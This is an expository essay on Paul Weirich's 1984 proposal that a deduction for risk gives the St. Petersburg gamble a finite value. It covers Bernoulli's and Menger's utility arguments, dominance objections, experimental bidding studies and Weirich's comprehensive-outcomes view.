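# Paul Weirich's Risk-Based Answer to the St. Petersburg Gamble

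## The gamble and what an answer to it must do

The St. Petersburg gamble is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, and $8 if it comes on the third, with the prize doubling at each further toss. The standard method of pricing gambles gives this one an infinite value, which would make it rational to pay any sum for a single turn, a conclusion almost nobody believes. In *The St. Petersburg Gamble and Risk* (1984), the philosopher Paul Weirich argued that the gamble is worth only a finite amount because its riskiness reduces its value.

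The problem was by then more than 270 years old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised a version with a die in a letter of September 1713 to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who replied that such problems were not difficult but never calculated the sum. Gabriel Cramér of Geneva replaced the die with a coin in 1728. In 1738 Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a solution in the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg, after which the gamble is named.

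### Why the expectation is infinite

For the first heads to come on toss n, the coin must land tails n − 1 times and then heads, which has probability 1/2^n. The prize in that case is $2^n. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives the same result every time:

| First heads on toss | Prize | Probability | Prize × probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 1/2 | $1 | $1 |
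| 2 | $4 | 1/4 | $1 | $2 |
| 3 | $8 | 1/8 | $1 | $3 |
| 4 | $16 | 1/16 | $1 | $4 |
| 10 | $1,024 | 1/1,024 | $1 | $10 |
| n | $2^n | 1/2^n | $1 | $n |

The expected value of the gamble is the sum of these products over all n, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no finite limit. The first N terms add up to N dollars, so the full sum exceeds any price a seller names.

However, the coin lands heads sooner or later with probability 1, and the player then collects a finite prize, usually a small one. Half of all players get $2, and three quarters get $4 or less. A prize above $25 requires four tails in a row at the start, a chance of one in 16, while a prize of about $1.1 trillion comes up about once in 1.1 trillion games. Robert Martin's earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1980 guess that "few of us would pay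 even $25 to enter such a game." Most people may not pay even close to that much. In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) took bids for one such gamble with a real payment at the end, and the bids were typically below twice the smallest payoff, which would be less than $4 for the prizes above.

What people bid does not settle what they ought to bid. An infinite price implies no formal contradiction, but it is still strange in itself. The philosopher James Joyce, cited in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, pointed out that an agent who values the gamble infinitely must prefer it to every prize it can pay, and so knows before the first toss that the result will be a disappointment.

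### Utility, and how Menger restored the problem

Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli both replied that we should add up utility, a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, instead of dollars. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Utility need not rise in proportion to money. Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), the English translation of the 1738 paper, gives the example of a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, yet the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. An extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many, which economists call diminishing marginal utility.

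Bernoulli supposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. It follows that utility grows as the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling of a fortune adds the same amount. Take a player with no other wealth whose utility for a sum of dollars is its logarithm. A prize of $2^n then has utility n × log 2, and the expected utility of the dollar gamble is

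log 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …).

Subtracting half of the sum in brackets from the whole sum leaves 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1, so the full sum is 2. The expected utility is therefore 2 × log 2, or log 4, which is the utility of $4. This player should be indifferent between the gamble and $4 in hand.

Bernoulli's own prizes began at one ducat instead of two, which halves the answer to two ducats for a player who owns nothing. The answer rises to about three ducats for someone with ten, four for someone with a hundred and six for someone with a thousand. Cramér had reached a similar figure by supposing that utility grows as the square root of money, which makes the gamble worth just under three ducats. He had also tried the cruder assumption that any sum above about 16.8 million ducats is worth no more than 16.8 million, which makes the gamble worth 13 ducats.

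In Bernoulli's theory, players are cautious only because of the shape of their utility curve for money. Suppose two people with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair toss. Each has an even chance of ending with 50 or 150 ducats, and by the logarithmic rule that prospect is worth less than 87 ducats, a loss of about 13. Neither player dislikes risk as such, so neither would be cautious if the prizes were adjusted to compensate for the curve.

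The mathematician Karl Menger exploited this in 1934. Suppose utility is the base-10 logarithm of the number of dollars, and heads on toss n now pays 10^(2^n) dollars. The prizes are $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on, and their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on. Multiplying these utilities by their probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then adding the results, again gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …. The economist Kenneth Arrow later generalized the argument. If utility increases without limit as money increases, then for every n some sum of money has utility 2^n, and a gamble with those sums as prizes has infinite expected utility. If utility rises more slowly with money, the prizes just have to be larger. Only an upper limit on utility blocks the construction, and that is a different answer from Bernoulli's.

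Peters (2011) objected that Menger's argument leaves out the price of the ticket. On a logarithmic scale, losing one's last ducat is an infinite loss, so Bernoulli's rule never recommends paying a whole fortune for a ticket, however large the prizes. Peters also noticed that in Menger's own version, which scales the prizes to the player's wealth, the smallest prize is more than six times that wealth, so staking a fortune on it would not be very foolish. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, denied that Menger had made an error and defended his result. Peters's point about the ticket is fair, but it concerns a buyer who may run out of money. A person who already owns a ticket to Menger's game gives up no wealth by selling it, and with logarithmic utility no finite offer is ever high enough. Nicolaus Bernoulli had framed the original puzzle in terms of selling, remarking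 that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

### Prizes in utility

The simplest way to avoid having to adjust the prizes for each new utility curve is to state them in units of utility. Weirich did this, following Menger, as the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player receives whatever goods give them 2^n units of utility. From here on, "the St. Petersburg gamble" means this version. Its expected utility is infinite by the same arithmetic as before, and diminishing marginal utility can no longer make it finite, because the prizes already account for it.

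What the larger prizes could be is a fair question. A limit to the enjoyment of each good does not establish a limit to utility, since a person who tires of ice cream can still enjoy Mozart, to use the older entry's example. The economist Robert Aumann suggested open-ended activities such as entering a monastery or doing research with possibly spectacular results. Days in heaven are another candidate. None of these proves that utility has no ceiling, but the problem arises even if every prize is finite, as long as each is twice as good as the one before.

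The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the offer in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, writing that anyone who makes it is "a liar, for he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank." If a treasury printed the money, inflation would reduce the value of the larger prizes until the expectation was finite. Jeffrey thought that similar limits apply to things money cannot buy, such as 2^n years of healthy life. Hájek replied in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* that in Jeffrey's own theory, rational choice depends on the agent's opinions, not on the facts about banks. If a player thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the offer is genuine, the expectation is still infinite. To avoid this, the player would have to be completely certain that no such game exists, and Jeffrey was hostile to such certainty in his theory of knowledge. Jeffrey's remark explains well why nobody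 would pay a stranger much for a ticket, but not what the gamble would be worth to someone who really had it.

Weirich's paper appeared a year after that edition and four years after Hacking's remark. Hacking had reported how little people would pay for the gamble, and Jeffrey had denied that the offer was genuine. Weirich treated the offer as genuine and tried to justify a finite price for the gamble.

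### Truncated gambles and dominance

A bank with limited funds can still sell a truncated St. Petersburg gamble, which stops after N tosses and pays nothing if heads has not come up by then. Each of the N possible prizes adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is N. In dollars, a casino that can pay $33,554,432 can offer 25 tosses, for an expected value of $25, and a casino with $1.1 trillion can offer 40 tosses, for an expected value of $40.

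Truncated gambles also provide an argument for the infinite price, based on dominance. This principle holds that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some case of positive probability. The full gamble dominates every truncated one because it pays the same when heads comes within N tosses and pays a large prize when heads comes later, where the truncated gamble pays nothing. In a 2006 passage that the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, Alan Hájek and Harris Nover concluded that the full gamble is worth more than a gamble worth 10, more than a gamble worth 1,000, and so on without end, and is therefore worth any finite price.

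The argument assumes that each truncated gamble is worth its expected utility. Anyone who wants a finite price and also accepts dominance must deny this. If the full gamble is worth 20 units, then the gamble truncated at 30 tosses is worth less than 20, although its expected utility is 30 and it has only finitely many prizes. A defender of the finite price must therefore revise the ordinary theory for some finite gambles as well as for infinite ones.

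### Four tests

An answer should first give the St. Petersburg gamble a *finite price*, meaning that some sure amount of utility must be at least as good as the gamble. This requirement does not include Hacking's figure of $25, because that figure is in dollars and nobody has a settled intuition about how many units of utility would be too many to give for the gamble.

Menger's trick leads to a second requirement: the price must stay finite under *raised prizes*. An answer that works for prizes of 2^n but fails when they grow as 4^n or faster does not solve the problem. Appealing to risk does not automatically meet this requirement. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that more people enter lotteries when the jackpot is unusually large, which suggests that a large enough prize can outweigh a dislike of gambling.

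The answer must also respect *dominance*, at least by never ranking a better gamble below a worse one. Expected utility meets this minimal requirement, but it can rank the two equally. Hájek describes a "Moscow game" in which every prize is one unit higher than in the St. Petersburg gamble. It is plainly better, but both gambles have infinite expected utility. A poorly chosen penalty for risk can even rank the better gamble lower. Suppose the penalty is a tenth of the variance, the average squared distance of the prizes from their mean, and compare getting nothing with a free one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 units. The free chance has an expected utility of 1 and a variance of 99, so its value is −8.9 and it ranks below getting nothing, even though the agent could not lose by taking it.

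Together these requirements imply that anyone who defends a finite price must hold that some chances are so small that no prize, however large, can raise their value above a certain limit. Otherwise, a large enough prize could make any chance, however small, as valuable as one likes. We could then choose, for each toss n, a prize so large that a 1/2^n chance of it alone is worth more than n units, and put all these prizes into one gamble. By dominance, the combined gamble would be worth more than every n, so its price would be infinite.

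Such a limit needs an independent reason, one that would persuade someone who had never heard of the St. Petersburg gamble. Menger complained of the "ad hoc character" of Bernoulli's logarithm, and the same complaint could be made against any rule designed to fit the puzzle. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon did offer an independent reason for ignoring probabilities of one in 10,000 or less. He argued that a healthy man of fifty-six ignores his chance of dying within the day, which is about that size. But the fact that people ignore a danger does not show that they are right to. The older entry describes a more promising case, in which a ticket costs a person's life savings of $100,000 and the chance of winning is one in a million. Refusing seems rational however large the prize, and the natural explanation is that buying the ticket would be too great a risk.

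## How Weirich's deduction for risk makes the price finite

Someone who pays 1,000 units of utility for the St. Petersburg gamble needs a prize of at least 1,024 to come out ahead. The first nine tosses must all land tails for that to happen, so the buyer loses with probability 511/512, and usually loses nearly the whole price. Cox, Kroll and colleagues (2018), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, credit Weirich with the view that a buyer who pays a lot for small chances of large prizes runs a big risk. Weirich proposed adding a separate allowance for that risk, which expected utility lacks.

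### The argument of the 1984 paper

Robert Martin wrote in successive versions of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Weirich included a factor for risk aversion in the calculation of expected utility, and that this puts a finite upper limit on what a rational agent would pay. Martin called the method complicated and left out the formula. In the 2001 version, he said with some hesitation that Weirich seems to have made risk depend on the whole gamble and the agent's current level of utility, instead of attaching a separate risk to each prize.

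According to Martin, Weirich makes the price finite by holding that bigger prizes can never compensate for the risk enough to make the gamble's total value unlimited, apparently because they also make the gamble riskier. Weirich's own "picturesque" version was that some number of birds in hand is "worth more than any number of birds in the bush."

Economists had tried deducting for risk before Weirich. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes. Keynes argued in 1921 that a gamble's value falls as its risk rises, other things being equal, and that the risk of this gamble grows relative to its expected payoff as more tosses are allowed. In 1976 John Sennetti applied a rule of this kind, measuring risk by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), and concluded that nobody would pay a large fee. Two years later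 Thomas Epps noticed that the rule rejects the gamble even when the ticket is free. Neugebauer, who dates Weirich's work to 1985, writes that Weirich solved the problem for raised prizes with a rule of this kind, but under special assumptions similar to a ceiling on utility or the neglect of small probabilities.

### What the deduction must take from each toss

Some arithmetic, which is ours and not Weirich's, shows why Epps was right. Take the gamble truncated at N tosses, whose expected utility is N. The average of the squared prizes is 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^N, or 2^(N+1) − 2. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of 2^(N+1) − 2 − N². Now let the deduction for risk be a tenth of the standard deviation:

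| Tosses allowed | Expected utility | Standard deviation | Value after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 30.7 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 44.1 | 5.6 |
| 14 | 14 | 180.5 | −4.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,448.0 | −124.8 |

The value peaks at nine tosses, so the rule ranks the ten-toss gamble below the nine-toss gamble, even though the ten-toss gamble dominates it. From 14 tosses on, the rule gives the gamble a negative value, although no prize is negative. Deducting a smaller fraction of the standard deviation only makes these problems start at a higher number of tosses, because each further toss adds one unit to the expected utility but raises the standard deviation by roughly 41%. If the rule deducts a thousandth of the standard deviation instead of a tenth, the value turns negative at 29 tosses.

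A workable deduction can never take more than the one unit that a further toss adds, or it will violate dominance. It must also take enough of each unit that the remainders have a finite sum. Taking nearly all of each unit is not always enough. A deduction that left 1/n of a unit at toss n would take 99% of the hundredth unit, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

Suppose instead that the first five tosses add a full unit each, and later tosses add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The fractions sum to 1, so the price is 6. For the ten-toss gamble, the total deduction is about 4.03 units, close to the 4.4 in the table. For the twenty-toss gamble, it is 14.00 units, compared with 144.8 under the standard-deviation rule.

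The full gamble's expected utility and its deduction for risk are both infinite, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. The price therefore has to come from the truncated gambles. Their values approach 6, and dominance implies that the full gamble is worth at least that much. To conclude that it is worth exactly 6, we must also assume that its value is the limit of their values.

### Whether larger prizes compensate for risk

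Martin objected that a large enough prize makes up for any dislike of risk. A cautious person who turns down a $1 ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $20 might accept if the prize were $100 or, if that isn't enough, $1,000. We can therefore use Menger's trick of raising the prizes against risk aversion too. If we raise each toss's prize until it again adds a full unit after the deduction for risk, the price of the St. Petersburg gamble is once more infinite.

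The objection succeeds against any deduction that takes a fixed share of what each toss adds. The schedule worth 6 can be read as such a deduction, leaving half of the sixth toss's contribution, a quarter of the seventh's, and so on. If the prizes are 4^n, toss n adds 4^n/2^n, or 2^n units, before any deduction. Half of the sixth toss's 64 units is 32, a quarter of the seventh's 128 is also 32, and every later toss leaves 32 as well, so the sum is infinite. Seidl (2013), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox at 300*, found more generally that suitable changes to the prizes, their utilities or the probabilities can remove the paradox or bring it back.

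Weirich replied that larger prizes bring more risk, so the deduction grows too. Martin found it "highly implausible" that raising a prize makes a game riskier, but it does by one familiar measure, the standard deviation. For fixed odds, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the prize. It is $6 for a one-in-ten chance of $20 and $300 for a one-in-ten chance of $1,000.

Weirich's answer still needs an argument that risk grows at the right rate. If we deduct a tenth of the standard deviation from the expected value, a one-in-ten chance of a prize is worth 70% of its expected value however large the prize, so a big enough prize does compensate for the risk. For chances below about one in a hundred, the deduction exceeds the expected value, and raising the prize of a free ticket makes the ticket worse. The ten-toss gamble with prizes of 4^n is worth −1,451, against 5.6 for the same gamble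 with prizes of 2^n, although every prize is larger.

A limit on how much each toss can add, whatever its prize, would work. Suppose toss n can add at most 32/2^n units after the deduction. Prizes of 2^n then give the same schedule as before and a price of 6. With prizes of 4^n, the tosses add 2, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1/2 and so on, for a price of 14. No prizes can push the price above 16 + 8 + 4 + …, which is 32. With prizes of 4^n, the deduction at toss 20 has to take nearly all of 1,048,576 units, compared with nearly all of one unit with the original prizes. For a larger prize always to make the gamble strictly better, each toss's contribution must also approach its limit without reaching it.

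The arithmetic is consistent, but it does not explain why an agent's concern about risk should cancel nearly all of every increase and never more. Martin argued that it would not. If the aversion to a gamble is finite and does not grow with the payoffs, while the utility of the prizes can grow without limit, then some increase must outweigh the aversion. If no increase is enough, Martin suspected that something else is at work, such as an upper limit on the utility of the prizes. Weirich can deny that the aversion stays fixed, but Martin's suspicion is still reasonable, because a ceiling of 32 on utility would produce the same prices of 6 and 14. The suspicion also fits Neugebauer's remark about special assumptions.

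The case for such a limit has to come from particular choices in which it seems right to refuse a gamble whatever the prize. Martin thought it would be pathological to refuse to risk $1 on a one-in-ten chance no matter how large the prize, and that someone who preferred a dollar's worth of birds in hand to any value of birds in the bush would need psychiatric help. That is surely correct, and it is consistent with Weirich's remark, which implies only that *some* number of birds in hand is better than any number in the bush. That number could be very large, and it could depend on the odds, as it does when toss n is limited to 32/2^n.

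Other examples of Martin's narrow down where a limit is plausible. Anyone who deposits their life savings in a sound bank accepts a tiny chance that both the bank and the deposit insurance will collapse, and refusing to deposit the money for that reason would be irrational, however much is at stake. Looking for a job or a publisher takes effort and each attempt will probably fail, but it is often worthwhile because success would be so valuable. So neither a large possible loss nor a small chance of gain is by itself enough reason to refuse. Refusal seems most reasonable when both are present, as with the ticket that costs $100,000 in life savings for one chance in a million.

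Even there, the 2001 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers an explanation that doesn't involve any special concern for risk. For the ticket's expected utility to justify buying it, the prize would have to be a million times as valuable as the savings. That means more than $100 billion, and far more once we allow for diminishing marginal utility. Our reluctance may show only that we cannot imagine anything that good. This weakens the main evidence for Weirich's premise but does not refute the premise, because a person could grant that such a prize exists, try to take its value seriously, and still think it reasonable to keep the savings.

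Martin is more sympathetic in his later version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He concedes that some such aversion makes sense, since people we do not consider crazy avoid paying huge sums for extremely improbable payoffs, but he adds that this may not be enough to answer the problem. Many people would also refuse to pay $100 for a one-in-a-hundred chance of $20,000, which has an expected value of $200. The St. Petersburg gamble is special because its expectation is infinite, and risk aversion does not change that. Weirich has a good answer to this objection. If a gamble's worth is its expected utility minus a deduction for risk, then expected utility alone no longer sets the price, and its being infinite does not have to be explained away.

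### People who like risk

Martin also objected that not everyone is averse to risk. People play lotteries and casino games that cost more than they return on average, and some say they enjoy the excitement. Such small bets are weak evidence about large stakes, since someone who spends $5 on a lottery ticket for the thrill may be unwilling to bet a house. However, Martin also noted that many people do risk very large sums on unlikely payoffs, and suggested that each person might need their own utility function.

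If attitudes to risk may differ in this way, Weirich's answer could mean either that rationality *permits* an agent to dislike risk enough to set a finite price, or that it *requires* the deduction for risk. On the first reading, a cautious person who refuses to pay 1,000 units makes no mistake, but someone indifferent to risk has nothing to deduct, so the gamble is still worth any price to that person. The second reading would make the price finite for every rational agent. Martin's summary supports both readings. Martin describes an upper limit on the rational entrance fee, which sounds like a requirement, but also says that no larger prizes would make the gamble attractive to an agent who is averse to risk, which restricts the claim to risk-averse agents.

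The requirement is much harder to defend than the permission, which is already enough to refute the claim that rationality requires everyone to pay any price. The requirement would have to rule out both indifference to risk and any aversion so mild that it leaves too much of what the later tosses add. It doesn't help to say that rational agents are risk-averse in the usual economic sense of valuing a gamble below its expected payoff. Neugebauer pointed out that when the expectation is infinite, every buyer with a finite price is risk-averse in this sense, including one who would pay 2^1,000 dollars. Calling buyers risk-averse therefore only restates that their price is finite. To explain the price, Weirich needs a measure of riskiness that we can apply before we know what the gamble is worth.

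### Experiments on low bids

Whether people bid low because they dislike risk is a separate, empirical question. A week before the game, Hayden and Platt gave 20 Duke University students $5 or $10 so that they would feel they were gambling with their own money. Prizes began at $1. Each student named a price, and if it was higher than a randomly chosen number, the student paid that number and played. The median bid was $1.75. In a hypothetical version with 220 responses, it was $1.50, although bids ranged from nothing to $50,000. Stopping the game after 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 flips gave expected values from $2.50 to $8.50, but typical bids stayed at $1.50 or $2.

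Of the 254 comments participants left to explain their bids, 11.4% mentioned an aversion to risk or gambling, and 41.3% referred to the chance of a particular outcome. Hayden and Platt concluded that people estimate the median payoff, the amount they have an even chance of reaching. But it is hard to tell from the comments whether people were estimating the median or worrying about risk. One person who bid $8 wrote of having a 12.5% chance of at least breaking even. Hayden and Platt counted that as reasoning about the median, yet the chance of losing money is a large part of what most people mean by risk. Bids per game also rose when people could play 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Hayden and Platt emphasized that the median payoff per game rises with repetition, but a disappointing average also becomes less likely, so a cautious player would bid more too.

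Neugebauer varied the largest prize. In one experiment, 232 economics students at the University of Granada bid their own money for a game with prizes starting at €1, and the highest bidder played for the second-highest bid. The results were:

| Largest prize | Expected payoff | Median bid |
|---|---|---|
| €16 | €3.00 | €1.10 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €1.58 |
| €64 | €4.00 | €1.50 |
| €128 | €4.50 | €1.94 |
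| €1,024 | €6.00 | €2.00 |

Bids in the four longer games did not differ significantly from one another. A survey of 361 people in Hannover showed a similar pattern. The median price people said they would pay rose from €1 to €3 as the largest prize went from €10 to €32, then stayed at €3 for largest prizes up to €1,000. These stated prices were probably too high, since only 19 of the 99 people who named €5 or more agreed to buy the game for €5 when interviewers offered it.

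Neugebauer inferred that people treat chances smaller than 1/32 as zero. We should also expect flat bids from people who deduct nearly everything the later tosses add, so the data fit Weirich's account about equally well. Neglecting small chances cannot be the whole explanation, because every median bid in Granada was well below the expected payoff even in the shortest game. Neugebauer agreed that risk aversion or loss aversion probably contributes.

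Cox and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by turning the prizes into losses. They offered 15 German students nine games, with the maximum number of tosses rising from one to nine. A student who accepted the game with n tosses received n euros, then paid back €2 if heads came on the first toss, €4 if it came on the second, and so on, or nothing if heads never came. The expected gain was zero in every game, so someone who likes risk should accept them all. But 40% of the students rejected the one-toss game, 47% the two-toss game and 67% the three-toss game, and the rejection rate kept rising with the number of tosses.

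Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with 86 students, using waiting time instead of money. To measure attitudes to risk, they had 36 of the students choose between a safer option, a wait of 30 or 40 minutes, and a riskier one, a wait of 5 or 60 minutes. By this test, 27 of the 36 were risk-seeking. The other 50 started with a wait of 10 or 45 minutes and could accept games that first shortened it by n minutes and then lengthened it by 2, 4, 8 or more. Again, they rejected games with more tosses more often, and nobody who started with 10 minutes accepted all nine games. Cox and colleagues concluded that neither the neglect of small probabilities nor Weirich's appeal to risk can explain this behavior.

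The researchers' evidence against neglect of small chances is strong. A student who ignored small chances would have ignored the longest waits and found the longer games more attractive. The evidence against risk aversion is weaker, because the researchers measured attitudes to risk in one group and offered the games to another. The waits in the risk test also never exceeded an hour, while the nine-toss game carried a one-in-512 chance of adding more than eight hours, so a student could be willing to gamble on half an hour and still refuse the nine-toss game.

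## Whether risk belongs inside the outcomes

A deduction for risk can enter the calculation at two points. Take a fair toss that pays 100 units of utility for heads and nothing for tails, and suppose that an agent's dislike of the risk amounts to d units. One method describes the outcomes narrowly, as 100 units or nothing. It gives an expected utility of 50, from which we then subtract d. The other method uses comprehensive outcomes, which include everything that follows from taking the gamble. The player runs the same risk whichever way the coin lands, so heads is worth 100 − d and tails is worth −d. The expected utility is then

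½(100 − d) + ½(−d) = 50 − d.

The two methods agree whenever the expected utility and the deduction d are both finite. The probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting d from the utility of every outcome lowers the expected utility by exactly d.

The choice between them still matters, because only someone who counts d in the outcomes, rather than subtracting it afterwards, can keep the principle that a gamble is worth its expected utility. Weirich concluded in 1984 that the St. Petersburg gamble has a finite utility if aversion to risk increases fast enough as the stakes rise, a conclusion that fits either method. Martin describes a factor for risk inside the calculation of expected utility, which suggests comprehensive outcomes, an approach Weirich defended explicitly in 1986.

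### What narrow outcomes leave out

In *Expected utility and risk* (1986), Weirich argued that the narrow version of the expected utility rule neglects attitudes to risk, and that no adjustment of the probabilities and utilities can make up for the omission. A puzzle devised by the French economist Maurice Allais shows the difficulty. People choose between A and B, and then between C and D. The table gives $1 million a utility of 100 and $5 million a utility of 150, and deducts a quarter of the standard deviation for risk:

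| Option | Expected utility | Standard deviation | Value after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing | 104 | 18.3 | 99.4 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 11 | 31.3 | 3.2 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 15 | 45.0 | 3.8 |

Many people choose A and D. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B implies that 11% of the utility of $1 million is more than 10% of the utility of $5 million. Preferring D to C implies the opposite, so no utilities for the three narrow outcomes can explain both choices. With the deduction for risk, both choices make sense, because moving from A to B introduces a risk where there was none, whereas C and D are both risky already.

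Only deductions between about 22% and 29% of the standard deviation produce both choices in the example, and such deductions violate dominance in other gambles. But the example still shows how comprehensive outcomes help. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a different outcome from winning nothing in D because the player has run a different risk, so the expected utility rule can give the two outcomes different utilities.

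Weirich applied the same idea to uncertain probabilities in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules* (2001). In a puzzle named after Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and another holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the $100 prize is for drawing red or green. Probabilities alone cannot explain this, because red and green cannot both be less likely in the second urn. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had suggested that a bet is riskier when the probabilities behind it are less reliable. Weirich agreed and proposed counting the extra risk in every outcome of the bet. If $100 is worth 100 units and the deductions for risk are 5 for the first urn and 15 for the second, the bets are worth 45 and 35 whichever color wins.

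Gärdenfors and Sahlin had instead used a separate decision rule. It discards probabilities that are too unreliable, finds each option's lowest expected utility under those that remain, and selects the option for which this minimum is highest. Weirich objected that a theory with narrow outcomes would also need rules for regret and everything else the outcomes leave out, and that these rules could conflict. Comprehensive outcomes bring all these considerations under one rule, which is a good reason to prefer them if that rule can handle every gamble we need to price.

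### Risk without a possible loss

In *Rational Responses to Risks* (2020), Weirich distinguished the chance of a bad event from the risk of an act as a whole, which is the volatility of its possible outcomes. Someone who pays 1,000 units for the St. Petersburg gamble faces a chance of a bad event, because the prize will probably be far smaller. If the ticket is a gift, its owner cannot lose anything, but the prizes still vary enormously. The gift has infinite expected utility, so putting a finite price on it requires a deduction for volatility alone. Calling the gift risky stretches the word, as Weirich acknowledged in 2001, because we usually call an option risky only if something bad could come of it.

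The distinction also helps settle whether rationality requires a finite price for the gamble or only permits one. Weirich held in 2020 that rationality strictly regulates attitudes to the chance of a bad event but is more permissive about attitudes to an act's volatility. He had already allowed in 2001 that an attraction to risk may sometimes be warranted. On this view, one rational agent may dislike volatility enough to put a finite price on the gamble, while another may not. Similarly, the 1984 conclusion holds only for agents whose aversion rises fast enough with the stakes.

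*Evaluation of an Act*, a chapter of the 2020 book, combines the two ways of counting risk. The expected-utility principle values an act at its expected utility. The mean-risk principle values it at its expected utility ignoring its risk, plus the intrinsic utility of the risk, which is how much the agent likes or dislikes the risk considered in isolation. For the toss, that intrinsic utility is −d. Weirich argued that the two parts can be added because an agent can evaluate each independently. Subtracting d afterwards is therefore a shortcut to the same answer, and the theory needs no extra rule for it.

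### Objections to comprehensive outcomes

Some theorists think that expected utility already accounts for risk, and that including risk in the outcomes therefore counts it twice. Weirich replied that risk is surely part of what happens when someone takes a risky option, and that leaving out anything the agent cares about makes the calculation unreliable.

Whether this reply works depends on how we measure utility. Economists usually infer it from choices among gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If economists set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $100 at 100, the utility of $40 is 50. That figure already reflects any dislike of the risk, so a further deduction would count it twice. This method would also rule out Weirich's answer to the St. Petersburg gamble from the start. A prize would count as 4 units only if the agent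 were indifferent between 2 units for certain and an even chance of the prize or nothing, so the deduction for that bet would be zero by definition.

Weirich therefore needs a measure of utility that does not depend on choices among gambles. In *Risk as a Consequence*, Weirich (2016) argues that whether to describe consequences narrowly or broadly depends on whether we evaluate options using only the agent's preferences or also independently defined probabilities and utilities. If we can ask how strongly someone wants each prize before offering any gamble, it also makes sense to ask how much they dislike the risk. Someone who thinks utilities only summarize choices will reject that starting point and therefore the deduction for risk.

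Independent utilities also help with the worry that comprehensive outcomes make the expected utility rule empty. We can make almost any choice look like maximizing expected utility by describing outcomes finely enough. Richard Pettigrew's blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) does this even for agents who follow Lara Buchak's rival rule. Weirich replied in the *Conclusion* of the 2020 book that the expected utility rule is substantive, because it governs each single choice and demands more than consistency among choices. An agent whose utilities are settled before the choice can fail to maximize expected utility.

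The account also threatens to be circular, because the risk of a gamble depends on the utilities of its outcomes, but the utilities of comprehensive outcomes already include the risk. Weirich answered that in normal cases the two reach an equilibrium. In the fair toss, the outcomes have utilities of 100 and 0, so the standard deviation is 50. If the deduction for risk is a tenth of that, the utilities fall to 95 and −5. They are still 100 apart, so the standard deviation is still 50, the deduction is still 5, and the equilibrium is reached at once.

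Other measures of risk take longer to settle. Suppose the deduction is 5 plus half the amount by which the tails outcome falls below zero. A deduction of 5 lowers tails to −5, which raises the deduction to 7.5, then to 8.75, and so on toward 10. The toss is then worth 40. But if we add twice the shortfall instead of half, the deduction goes from 5 to 15, 35 and 75 and never settles. For abnormal cases, Weirich used a rule from the statistician I. J. Good, which permits any option that maximizes expected utility under at least one of the agent's admissible assignments of probability and utility. That may be reasonable advice when the assignments cycle, but it does not provide a single price.

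Finally, comprehensive outcomes are hard to evaluate, because the agent has to consider money, risk and everything else together. Weirich accepted this difficulty in 2001, on the grounds that decision theory needs firm foundations more than easy rules of thumb. Weirich drew an analogy with the law of excluded middle, which holds that every sentence is either true or not true. Vague sentences seem to violate this law, but logicians can restrict it to sentences with definite truth values and still build on it, even if it is sometimes hard to tell which sentences those are. The mean-risk principle is a more practical answer, because an agent who can evaluate the prizes and the risk separately can add the results without imagining each combination. Weirich had already used the literature on mean-risk rules in 1986 to apply the broad version to realistic decisions.

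### Infinity minus infinity

These replies all concern gambles with finite values. Now suppose that the deduction for the full St. Petersburg gamble is 1,000 units. The comprehensive outcome of heads on toss n is worth 2^n − 1,000, and multiplying by its probability gives 1 − 1,000/2^n. The first N tosses therefore add up to

N − 1,000 × (1 − 1/2^N).

This is roughly 1,000 after 2,000 tosses and grows without limit, so the gamble's value is still infinite. Any other finite deduction would also leave it infinite.

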